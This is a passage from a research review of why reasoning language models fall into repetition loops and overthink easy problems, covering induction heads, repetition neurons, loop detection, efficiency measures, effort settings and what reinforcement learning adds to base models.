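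Little evidence connects these results to text. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) tested open language models with different reasoning budgets. As the budget grew, a distilled reasoning model's score fell from 0.82 to 0, and a non-reasoning model's fell from 1.0 to 0.47. The paper describes the similarity to hidden-state models as "a shared failure shape, not mechanism identity", since such scores cannot establish that the mechanism is the same.

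*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, moved closer to an exactly repeating cycle of internal states as their loops continued. A reasoning model at low temperature returned to similar states without settling into an exact cycle. With thinking turned off, the same model never looped, and it solved 42% to 48% of a set of 20 problems at every temperature from 0.2 to 1. Its loops therefore depended on the long trace. But this evidence comes from one reasoning model, whose answers without thinking may have been too short for a loop to develop.

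## What happens inside a model during a loop

If reasoning models inherit their loops from the base model, those loops should involve the same parts of the network as loops in base models. Several research groups have examined which parts are active when a model loops, and some have switched those parts off or on. Most studied only base models or only reasoning models, so the comparison is largely indirect.

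### Induction heads and repetition neurons

These models are Transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network made up of units called neurons.

Some attention heads specialize in copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that makes B more likely after A if B followed A earlier in the text. In the sequence "A B C A B", it should favor C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains how two heads do this together. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C includes the information that B came before it. At the second B, the induction head uses this information to attend to C and raise its probability. After C, the same process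 favors A and then B, so a model that relied only on this circuit would repeat "A B C" forever.

Models need this circuit for ordinary work. Induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as models get much better at learning from examples in the prompt, and removing the heads from a small model damages that ability. Many heads contribute to copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing heads one at a time, starting with those that copied least, reduced copying ability almost linearly from the first removal.

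Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to repetition. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four pretrained models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron $n$, they compared its average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30:

$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n^{\text{after}}-\bar a_n^{\text{before}}$$

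Only a few neurons had a large difference, and the activation of the strongest ones kept rising as the repetition continued. Most were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle group detects the repetition and the last-layer group drives the copying.

They then set these neurons to zero in 100 new texts per model, starting where each text had begun to repeat. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, which was more than when they switched off random neurons. Raising the neurons' activation caused some texts that had not been repetitive to start repeating. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence normally and then began copying what it had written before the intervention. Raising the activation of random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer, so a general disturbance can start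 a loop too.

Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of repetition to these neurons, but this is a loose estimate because other parts of the network may compensate when the neurons are off. How the neurons relate to induction heads is also unsettled. The two shared some layers in Gemma-2B but did not align strongly in Pythia or LLaMA. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that repetition neurons often amplify copying signals from induction heads.

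In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found similar control points with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Strengthening certain features increased repetition in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and switching them off reduced it. Llama-3.1-8B is the base model from which DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

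### One base model, two ways to loop

Even in a single base model, identical loops can depend on different attention heads. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding. About 82% of these openings led to repetition. They then gave the model each repeated passage twice in a row, without the opening, so that it would produce the same loop by copying from the prompt.

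After a natural opening, the model was confident from the first round, but after a bare repeated passage it became confident only around the second. In the natural loops, many attention heads contributed to the repetition and none strongly counteracted it. In the loops that began with a repeated passage, a few heads accounted for most of the repetition and some counteracted it. Two heads contributed in both settings, but after a natural opening they reached full strength only once the text contained two copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can start through another mechanism and then activate the ordinary copying mechanism.

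The researchers inferred each head's contribution from its output and didn't switch any heads off, so the roles they assign to individual heads are tentative. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, relied on the same two heads in both settings.

### The course of a reasoning loop

Duan and colleagues give the most detailed account of a loop in a reasoning model, based mainly on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. They found that in a statement loop, the model repeats ideas before it repeats words. They averaged the final layer's hidden states (lists of numbers the network computes at each token) over each sentence, then used these averages to sort the sentences of a trace into 200 clusters. In the traces they plotted, the model began cycling through the same few clusters while still changing its wording. Sentences in these clusters mostly expressed doubt or proposed another attempt.

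To test whether this was a reliable warning, they gave each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$ for how much its hidden state resembled a loop, and added up the scores in excess of a normal level $r$:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

One odd sentence has little effect on $S_i$, but a run of them raises it. The researchers triggered an alarm when $S_i$ stayed above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight reasoning models, this caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before verbatim repetition began, with an average lead of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. For Qwen3-8B, it caught 64% of loops and raised false alarms on 30% of normal traces. At those rates, if one trace in ten looped, about four in five alarms would be false. Signs of semantic repetition therefore often precede a loop, but they also appear in many traces that never loop.

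Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 non-looping samples and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before verbatim repetition and received an unusually large share of attention. They call these words high-entropy tokens, because the model is typically uncertain when it chooses them, and conclude that attention to them drives the loop. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because having more of these words in a sample raises their combined share of attention even if each one gets no more than usual, and the researchers didn't block the attention to see whether the loop still formed.

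Once verbatim repetition starts, the model's uncertainty collapses. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while two tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 give about 0.01 bits. Duan and colleagues saw entropy drop to nearly zero at the start of both statement and number loops, while it kept fluctuating in normal reasoning. Mahaut and Franzon saw entropy fall in Pythia's loops too, so the drop looks much the same in base models.

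The hidden states also stop changing from round to round. Duan and colleagues compared the hidden state of a token, such as the "But" at the start of a paragraph, with that of the same token one round earlier. In later rounds, the two states pointed in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity approached 1), and the distance between them fell almost to zero. This reveals little about what started the loop, because a network given almost the same recent text will compute almost the same state whatever the cause.

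Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to a "V-shaped" attention pattern, in which the model attends mostly to the start of the text and to the latest 128 tokens. Normal text shows this pattern too, but in a loop the recent tokens are themselves repetitions, so attending to them encourages more repetition. Attention to recent text can't be the whole explanation, though. If each round is 300 tokens long, the model has to attend to text well over 128 tokens back to copy the next word from the previous round. Induction heads could do that, but Duan and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

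Number loops can start without any increase in doubt, when a long calculation correctly produces a run of repeated digits that fills the recent text. Base models produce these loops about as often as reasoning models do, so number loops are more likely than doubt-driven loops to be inherited entirely from the base model.

Language models attend heavily to the start of a text, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that long repetition disrupts the circuit behind this pattern. They link the disruption to a failure in which a model told to repeat one word drifts into unrelated text. Repetition can therefore break down as well as reinforce itself, at least when a single word is repeated.

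### Removing repeated text from a model's memory

Most of this evidence about attention is correlational, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened directly in *LoopGuard*. They used prompts designed to cause loops, such as strict JSON extraction from long news articles and instructions to keep correcting and expanding a draft. (Their benchmark, LoopBench, is unrelated to the one of the same name by Duan and colleagues.) During loops, some attention heads locked onto a short stretch of recent text. Smaller models collapsed sooner and more often.

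Their analysis shows why such a loop can keep going. An attention head compares a query $q_t$ from the current token with a key $k_i$ from each earlier token, and attends most where they match. Many models encode position so that the resulting score, $s_{t,i}$, depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where they are in the text. If the text repeats every $P$ tokens, the queries and keys nearly repeat as well, so

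$$s_{t,i}\approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

The head therefore attends to the same relative positions as in the previous round of the loop and passes on nearly the same information. This applies to both base and reasoning models.

Software stores old keys and values (the information that heads pass on) in a cache to avoid recomputing them. Xu, Wu and colleagues say that reusing this cache stabilizes loops. A complete cache can't cause a loop by itself, since it holds what the model would otherwise recompute. But some software saves memory by keeping only the tokens that get the most attention, which can make a loop worse because those are the repeated tokens.

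When the researchers detected a loop, they deleted the repeated text from the cache and kept the instructions, a sparse sample of older text and some recent tokens. The share of runs that looped fell by more than 90 percentage points, which is good evidence that repeated text in the cache sustains a loop. The result doesn't show which attention heads are responsible, because deleting the text removes the material that any copying mechanism would use.

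### Does a model know that it is looping?

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, measured how much of a reasoning trace is useless repetition. They divided traces at blank lines and flagged any chunk that was at least 0.99 similar to an earlier one, according to a separate model that compares meanings. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, flagged chunks contained 57% to 63% of all the tokens from three distilled R1 models at temperature 0. The share of flagged chunks depended heavily on temperature:

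| Chunks flagged at temperature 0 / 0.6 | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51% / 37% | 78% / 19% | 88% / 42% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24% / 8% | 52% / 11% | 73% / 25% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% / 8% | 63% / 14% | 60% / 18% |

At temperature 0, 82% to 98% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's chunks after this repetition began were repetitive, which supports Xie and colleagues' claim that models rarely escape it. At temperature 0.6, the figure was 77% on the grade-school problems but only 14% on AIME, where the model usually went on to write something new. The similarity threshold is strict enough to miss many wait spirals.

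They then trained a linear classifier to detect loops from the hidden state at the blank line after each chunk. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the classifier was right 90% to 94% of the time at temperature 0 and 78% to 94% at 0.6. Duan and colleagues used a similar classifier to separate looping from normal states and got 99% or more.

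The classifier can detect a loop from a model's hidden state even if nothing in the model uses that information to recognize the loop, so its accuracy doesn't establish Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the models are "self-aware" when trapped. A model computes its next-token probabilities from its hidden state, and those probabilities are extremely lopsided in a loop, so the state has to be different. Some of the accuracy may also come from position. The researchers labelled every chunk after the start of a loop as looping, including chunks that weren't repetitive, so looping chunks tended to come late in a trace.

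Hiraoka and Inui found repetition neurons, which also signal repetition, in ordinary pretrained models, so a detectable signal is neither new nor specific to reasoning. To show that a model detects its own looping in any useful sense, researchers would have to show that the signal affects the model's behavior, for instance that strengthening it makes the model stop or report the problem. GPT-5.4-mini's loop over software tools showed that even a correct report may not help.

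### Where "wait" comes from

Loops that start with self-correction raise a separate question, which is whether the tendency to write "wait" already exists in the base model. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model. They used a crosscoder, which describes the internal activity of both models with one list of features, in this case 32,768. For each feature $j$, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if the feature were absent:

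$$m_j=P(\text{wait})-P(\text{wait}\mid f_j=0)$$

Troitskii and colleagues examined the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Many in both groups existed in both the base model and the reasoning model. None of the 50 that promoted "wait" was found only in the base model. Some in each group were found only in the reasoning model, and more of these suppressed "wait" than promoted it. Reasoning training seems to have reused existing features and added new ones, including some that suppress self-correction. A wait spiral could therefore result from weak suppression as well as strong promotion. The researchers warn that this way of assigning features to models is imperfect.

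When the researchers strengthened some of the features that promote "wait" on one test prompt, the model soon began to write "WaitWait…". This looks like a loop, but their best guess is that these features just make the word more likely, and strong interventions often produce broken text. On 100 mathematics problems, strengthening one promoting feature for the first 100 tokens made the typical response 45% longer and reduced accuracy from 81% to 61%. Strengthening three features that suppress "wait" also lengthened responses, by 21% to 39%, with little change in accuracy. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't require making "wait" more likely.

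Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on the same two models in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They had the base model read traces written by the reasoning model and recorded the base model's internal activity shortly before each point where the reasoning model had backtracked. They then subtracted the average activity across the traces to get a direction associated with backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activity made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activity had no effect. A direction taken from the reasoning model was similar (cosine similarity about 0.74) and also had no effect on the base model.

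This is the best evidence from inside a model for the view that training teaches it to act on something it already represents. But Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed any backtracking that the base model phrased differently. The direction was also active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, so it can only be part of the mechanism. And a model that backtracks more isn't necessarily more likely to loop.

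### A shared mechanism would not mean a shared cause

The later stages of a loop look similar in base and reasoning models, with confidence rising and entropy falling in both. The simplest explanation is an inherited copying mechanism. But this similarity is evidence about why loops last, and loops that start for different reasons can last for the same reason. In Pythia, natural and copied loops shared some attention heads but began differently. The star-graph models could also start looping without a rise in confidence.

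Nobody appears to have tested the same repetition circuits in a base model and in the reasoning model made from it. Ward and colleagues compared such a pair but studied backtracking rather than repetition. Duan and colleagues found fewer high-entropy tokens in text from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct than in reasoning traces, but they compared word counts, and the Qwen model is instruction-tuned, not a base model. Vera Zúñiga cites a comparison of a model before and after instruction tuning. The tuning greatly improved the model's ability to follow instructions but left it in the same category on the two-token repetition test. This suggests that some repetitive tendencies survive later training, but the comparison involved neither reasoning training nor long text.

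Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B would be a good pair for the missing experiment, since Yao and colleagues have already found repetition features in the base model. Researchers could give both models the same half-finished loop, switch off those features, and measure how often each model stops repeating. If this had the same effect in both, the mechanism that sustains loops would probably be inherited. To learn whether what starts loops is inherited too, they would have to switch off the same features before any repetition began and count how many loops still started.

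## Overthinking on easy problems: what has been measured

A reasoning model can waste most of its tokens without entering a loop. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked early reasoning models and instruction-tuned models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on average than the instruction-tuned models to reach the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview gave 13 solutions in 901 tokens, all with the answer 5. It stated the sum, split it into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic.

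### How much of a trace is wasted

Chen and colleagues proposed two measures of waste. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response that the model has written by the time it first reaches the correct answer. If a response has $n$ tokens and its first correct answer is complete after $m$ of them, this is

$$E=\frac{m}{n}$$

A response with no correct answer scores 0. A model's outcome efficiency on a test set is its average score over all questions. Process efficiency is the share of tokens that are in solutions that try a new strategy, whether or not those solutions are correct.

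In the response about 2 plus 3, the first solution took 39 of the 901 tokens, so the outcome efficiency is 4.3%. The 13 solutions used seven strategies. The solutions that introduced these strategies took 39, 109, 39, 29, 29, 19 and 59 tokens. That is 323 tokens in total, so the process efficiency is 35.8%.

Most responses were less extreme. ASDIV contains elementary-school word problems, and MATH500 contains competition problems of varying difficulty:

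| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Solutions | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6% | 166 | 1.0 | 95.6% | 100% |
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 742 | 3.5 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 845 | 4.5 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 75.4% | 553 | 1.0 | 75.4% | 100% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 2,408 | 3.2 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
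| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 2,704 | 4.3 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

The instruction-tuned model gives one solution and stops, so its outcome efficiency equals its accuracy. When a reasoning model's response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. Later solutions corrected a wrong first answer in a few responses, but most confirmed an answer that was already right. The second solution often used the same strategy as the first, which makes it a poor check because it would probably repeat any mistake in the method.

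R1 also gave more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones, averaging 4.6 on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.9 on the two hardest. Its responses to hard problems were still longer, because each solution took more tokens.

### Rumination and missing information

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, distinguished useful reconsideration from what they call rumination. They found that R1 usually defines the problem, works through it once at length, and then goes through several shorter cycles of reconsideration. R1 tries a new approach in some cycles, but in others it returns to one it has already examined, which is rumination. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. R1 quickly gets 3 bolts, then checks three times whether "half that much" might refer to something other than the blue fiber.

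The researchers measured rumination as the share of five-word sequences that repeat earlier ones. On mathematics problems, this share rose with difficulty, so rumination isn't specific to easy questions. Part of the rise may be due to length, since longer texts tend to repeat more phrases. But length is unlikely to explain all of it, because the share didn't follow the length of the reasoning across four kinds of task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens, and the researchers could cut its output by nearly half with little loss of accuracy.

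Questions with missing information are a cleaner test, because no amount of calculation can answer them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. They compared response lengths with those for the intact problems, and measured how often each model pointed out the gap and declined to answer:

| Model | Tokens, intact problem | Tokens, number missing | Declined when number missing |
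|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (instruction-tuned) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT (instruction-tuned) | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The instruction-tuned models wrote slightly less when a number was missing, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. R1's use of "wait" rose from 3.5 to 14.4 per response, and its use of "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" rose about tenfold. In 95.5% of its responses, R1 raised the possibility that the problem was unsolvable, on average at about the second step, but it declined to answer in only 16.5%. Failure to notice the missing number therefore can't explain most of the extra length. The result for o1 shows that reasoning training doesn't have to make a model worse at declining to answer.

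Fan and colleagues also showed that a model can learn this behavior by imitation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. On grade-school problems, the model then wrote much longer responses to both intact and incomplete questions, and it declined to answer less often. They attribute the original behavior to reinforcement learning that didn't control length enough, but they didn't test this. They also didn't fine-tune a model on 50 long responses to solvable problems, so it's unclear whether the formulas had to be unsolvable or whether any long responses would have had the same effect.

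### A different meaning of overthinking in agents

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (*The Danger of Overthinking*, 2025) studied models that fix bugs in real software by running commands and reading the results. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 3,908 attempts for this tendency on a scale from 0 to 10, without information about whether the fix had worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.505 and other models 2.228, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs.

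An agent can get a high overthinking score without producing a long trace. Planning endlessly leads to a high score, but so does issuing several commands without waiting for results, or giving up early because the agent predicts failure. OpenAI's o1 scored higher at low reasoning effort (2.774) than at high effort (2.426), so here more reasoning tokens went with less overthinking.

The gap between the two group averages is also weak evidence about training, because the groups contain different models. Some closely matched pairs scored about the same. QwQ-32B scored 2.28 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31, and R1 scored close to DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model built on the same base. However, the smaller distilled R1 models scored higher than Qwen2.5 models, 6.700 against 5.001. The way the agent issued commands mattered at least as much. When o1 could call tools through its built-in interface,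 its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05.

### Correct answers that a model later loses

Extra reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people around a table with three of them together. It reaches 720, the correct answer, on its first attempt. It then gets 240 by another method, keeps comparing the two, and by its 20th cycle has a third answer, 480.

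In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmful overthinking, where a model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it, from verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but leaves the answer intact. They cut each reasoning trace after every line and forced the model to answer from what it had written so far. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 got 58.3% of answers right when it finished normally, but would have got 91.7% right if it had always stopped at the first point where a forced answer was correct. It would then have stopped after about 30 lines on average instead of 373.

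This overstates how much a better stopping rule could achieve. The researchers used the answer key to find the stopping point, and a trace of hundreds of lines gives a model hundreds of chances to guess correctly. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, whereas harmful overthinking was about twice as common on questions with free-form answers. That makes pure guessing a less likely explanation, but a model can also try a plausible answer, drop it for good reasons, and return to it later, so an answer forced partway through isn't necessarily one the model had settled on.

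In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers at each stopping point to reduce the role of luck. In six open models, 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below the peak. On MATH500, 78.8% of tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On the harder GPQA Diamond science questions, a smaller share, 61.4%, came after the peak, but accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

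Some of that fall could still be noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly stays at 50% throughout a trace with 30 stopping points. With 16 answers sampled at each point, the best point would score about 75% by luck, which would look like a loss of 25 points by the end. The excess on MATH500 is more reliable, because the models answered nearly all of those questions correctly from early on. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found broadly similar waste in five models, with 41–52% of reasoning tokens coming after the model had committed to its final answer.

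Setting the same token limit for every question avoids picking the luckiest point in each trace, which overstates the harm from overthinking. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter R1 model answered 55.6% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions out of 198. This method probably understates the harm, because a single limit can't suit every question.

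Models also abandon correct solutions when no one forces them to answer early. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) examined 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models at spatial puzzles solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. In 58 of them, the model had worked out the correct solution in its reasoning, and in 36 of those it went back to its original mistake. These counts cover only failures, so they don't show how often reconsidering helped.

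### Can a model tell when it has finished?

Researchers at Beihang University and ByteDance argue that it can. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, first confirmed the problem on MATH-500 (the same set as MATH500), where three models kept reasoning past the first correct step in more than half of their correct responses. They then replaced ordinary sampling with a search that extends several candidate traces at once and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token:

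$$\Phi=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the tokens written so far. The search ends when the end-of-reasoning marker appears among a candidate's likely next tokens. On 100 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 3,126 reasoning tokens and 84% accuracy with ordinary sampling at temperature 1. With the search, it averaged about 2,200 tokens and 92% accuracy. As the search considered more candidates, the marker tended to be the top choice when it appeared.

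So the model gives high probability to shorter traces that work, and ordinary sampling often misses them. This does not show that the model has a reliable signal for when to stop. The search favors short traces because it accepts the first candidate to finish, and it compares several candidates, which a model writing a single trace cannot do. A model could assign high probability to ending a clean, direct solution and still lack a reliable signal for ending the hesitant one it is actually writing.

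### Effort settings and the newest models

By late 2026, users could choose how much most leading models reason. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) describes settings from none to max for OpenAI's models and from low to max for Claude, and notes that open models often default to the highest level.

Models can cost more to run on easy tasks at higher effort settings, even when the extra effort gains nothing. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On software tasks of this kind, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made about twice as many calls. They conclude that effort works like a fixed multiplier rather than a budget that a model leaves unspent when the task is easy. At higher settings, agents also took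 more steps to verify their work, whether they passed or failed the task.

Lowering reasoning effort doesn't always save tokens. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning turned off and 5.4 at low effort on agent tasks it solved in both settings, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 1,600 tokens per solved task at every effort level, because it solved fewer tasks at lower levels.

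At a fixed setting, some of the newest models do adjust to difficulty. Ding and colleagues ranked their puzzles by how often ten models failed them, then compared the reasoning on the hardest and easiest quarters:

| Model | Reasoning on hardest quarter, relative to easiest | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3 times | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0 times | 44.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.9 times | 57.9% |
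| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.8 times | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max | At most 1.07 times | 30.1–37.1% |

GPT-6 Astra used 319 reasoning tokens per attempt on average, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0% of the puzzles. Kimi ran at high effort because it has no medium setting, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The whole set may also have been difficult for the models that barely adjusted their token use, since they failed about two-thirds of it. Still, a strong model no longer has to produce long reasoning, although others continue to use many tokens on tasks that don't need them. None of these studies repeated the 2 plus 3 test on the newest models, and spatial puzzles aren't a good guide to how those models handle trivial arithmetic.

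### When is a trace too long?

Whether extra checking is wasteful depends on how serious an error would be. In Chen and colleagues' results, R1 scored 1.5 points higher than Llama on elementary-school problems and used 679 more tokens per question, or about 45,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, compared with about 10,000 on MATH500. These are only rough estimates because the models differ in more than their reasoning. At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, each additional correct answer would cost 5 cents on MATH500 and 23 cents on the elementary-school problems, which is a lot for a homework exercise but very little for a drug dose.

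Measures such as outcome efficiency don't account for this. They also rely on knowing the correct answer, which a model doesn't have when it decides whether to check its work. A figure like 64.3% is therefore an upper limit on avoidable waste, not an estimate of it. Users have a similar problem. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the buyer can't judge even afterwards how much of the service was necessary.

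But the serious consequences of an error don't justify a check that repeats the same method on the same numbers, or a long response to an unanswerable question that ends in an invented answer. They also don't explain how models distribute their checks. If errors are equally serious on every problem, a model should check most where it is most likely to be wrong, yet R1 gave more solutions to the easiest problems than to harder ones.

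### What separates overthinking from base-model degeneration

Overthinking persists at temperature 1, where looping in base models mostly disappears. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview at that temperature, and even the shortest correct response contained 2.5 solutions on average. Much of the excess is new text, since about two-thirds of the tokens in their tests belonged to solutions with a new strategy. QwQ stopped after two to four solutions in 76% to 80% of cases, which looks more like a learned routine than a loop in which each repetition makes the next more likely.

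The search experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Searching for highly probable traces in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made the reasoning shorter and more accurate, whereas greedy decoding in GPT-2 produced highly probable text that was mostly loops. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments used different search methods and greedy decoding still causes loops in the distilled model. But it would be surprising if excessive checking came simply from a model's preference for probable text.

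Overthinking and repetition loops aren't completely separate. Rumination involves some repeated phrases, and the near-copies that Xie and colleagues found on grade-school problems were much more common in the smallest distilled R1 model than in the larger ones. Some apparent overthinking in small models may therefore be the older kind of repetition.

This evidence favors training as the cause of repeated checking on easy questions. Instruction-tuned models gave one solution to each of the same problems, and 50 example traces were enough to make one of them write at length. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers is a plausible source, but these studies didn't compare models before and after that training.

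They also didn't test base models, so part of the contrast could be due to instruction tuning making the other models' answers shorter. The checking behavior may already exist in the base model, as the work on backtracking directions suggests, with later training determining how often it appears.

Overthinking also occurs outside reasoning models. Some instruction-tuned agents planned too much and acted too little. On formulas with undefined variables, the instruction-tuned Phi-3-medium averaged 1,465 tokens, more than o1's 1,123, while the other four instruction-tuned models averaged between 204 and 453. Reasoning training can't be the cause of Phi-3's high average, but a few looping responses could be.

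## Training runs: what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Researchers can see what reinforcement learning contributes by examining the same model before, during and after training. Several teams have done this for self-checking and response length, but few have counted repetition loops.

### Self-checking before any reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. They searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and also had GPT-4o-mini look for self-checking, since either method alone made mistakes. Nearly all the base models sometimes checked themselves. On a question about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Liu and colleagues counted a question as showing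 self-checking if any of eight responses to it did, so a high count doesn't mean that a typical response contained self-checking.

DeepSeek-V3-Base can't have copied this habit from reasoning models, because its training data ends in July 2024, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, and the first reasoning models came out later. It could have learned the habit from people or from the ordinary chatbot answers that DeepSeek found among its web pages. The wording also varies by model family. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and "re-evaluate", Llama models tended to write "think again", and the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining text cause this variation.

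The Qwen results are harder to interpret because Qwen2.5 base models answered every question even without a template prompting them to, which suggests that their pretraining included question-and-answer pairs. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, so it is closer to a pure text predictor and better evidence of what pretraining alone can produce.

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a run that started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Words associated with reflection and checking already appeared in the model's answers before the first training step. Early in training, the model also tended to write overlong, meaningless text, including repetition and gibberish, so the researchers limited its output to about 8,000 tokens at first and later raised the limit to 20,000. They don't report how often it repeated itself, but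 a problem that appears this early probably came from the base model.

### Why Qwen and Llama respond differently

A base model's existing behavior affects what it can gain from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

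Qwen's responses became longer and more accurate from around step 30, as it began to check results and abandon failing approaches more often. Llama rarely did either at any point in training. Even before training, Qwen did both more often than Llama, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

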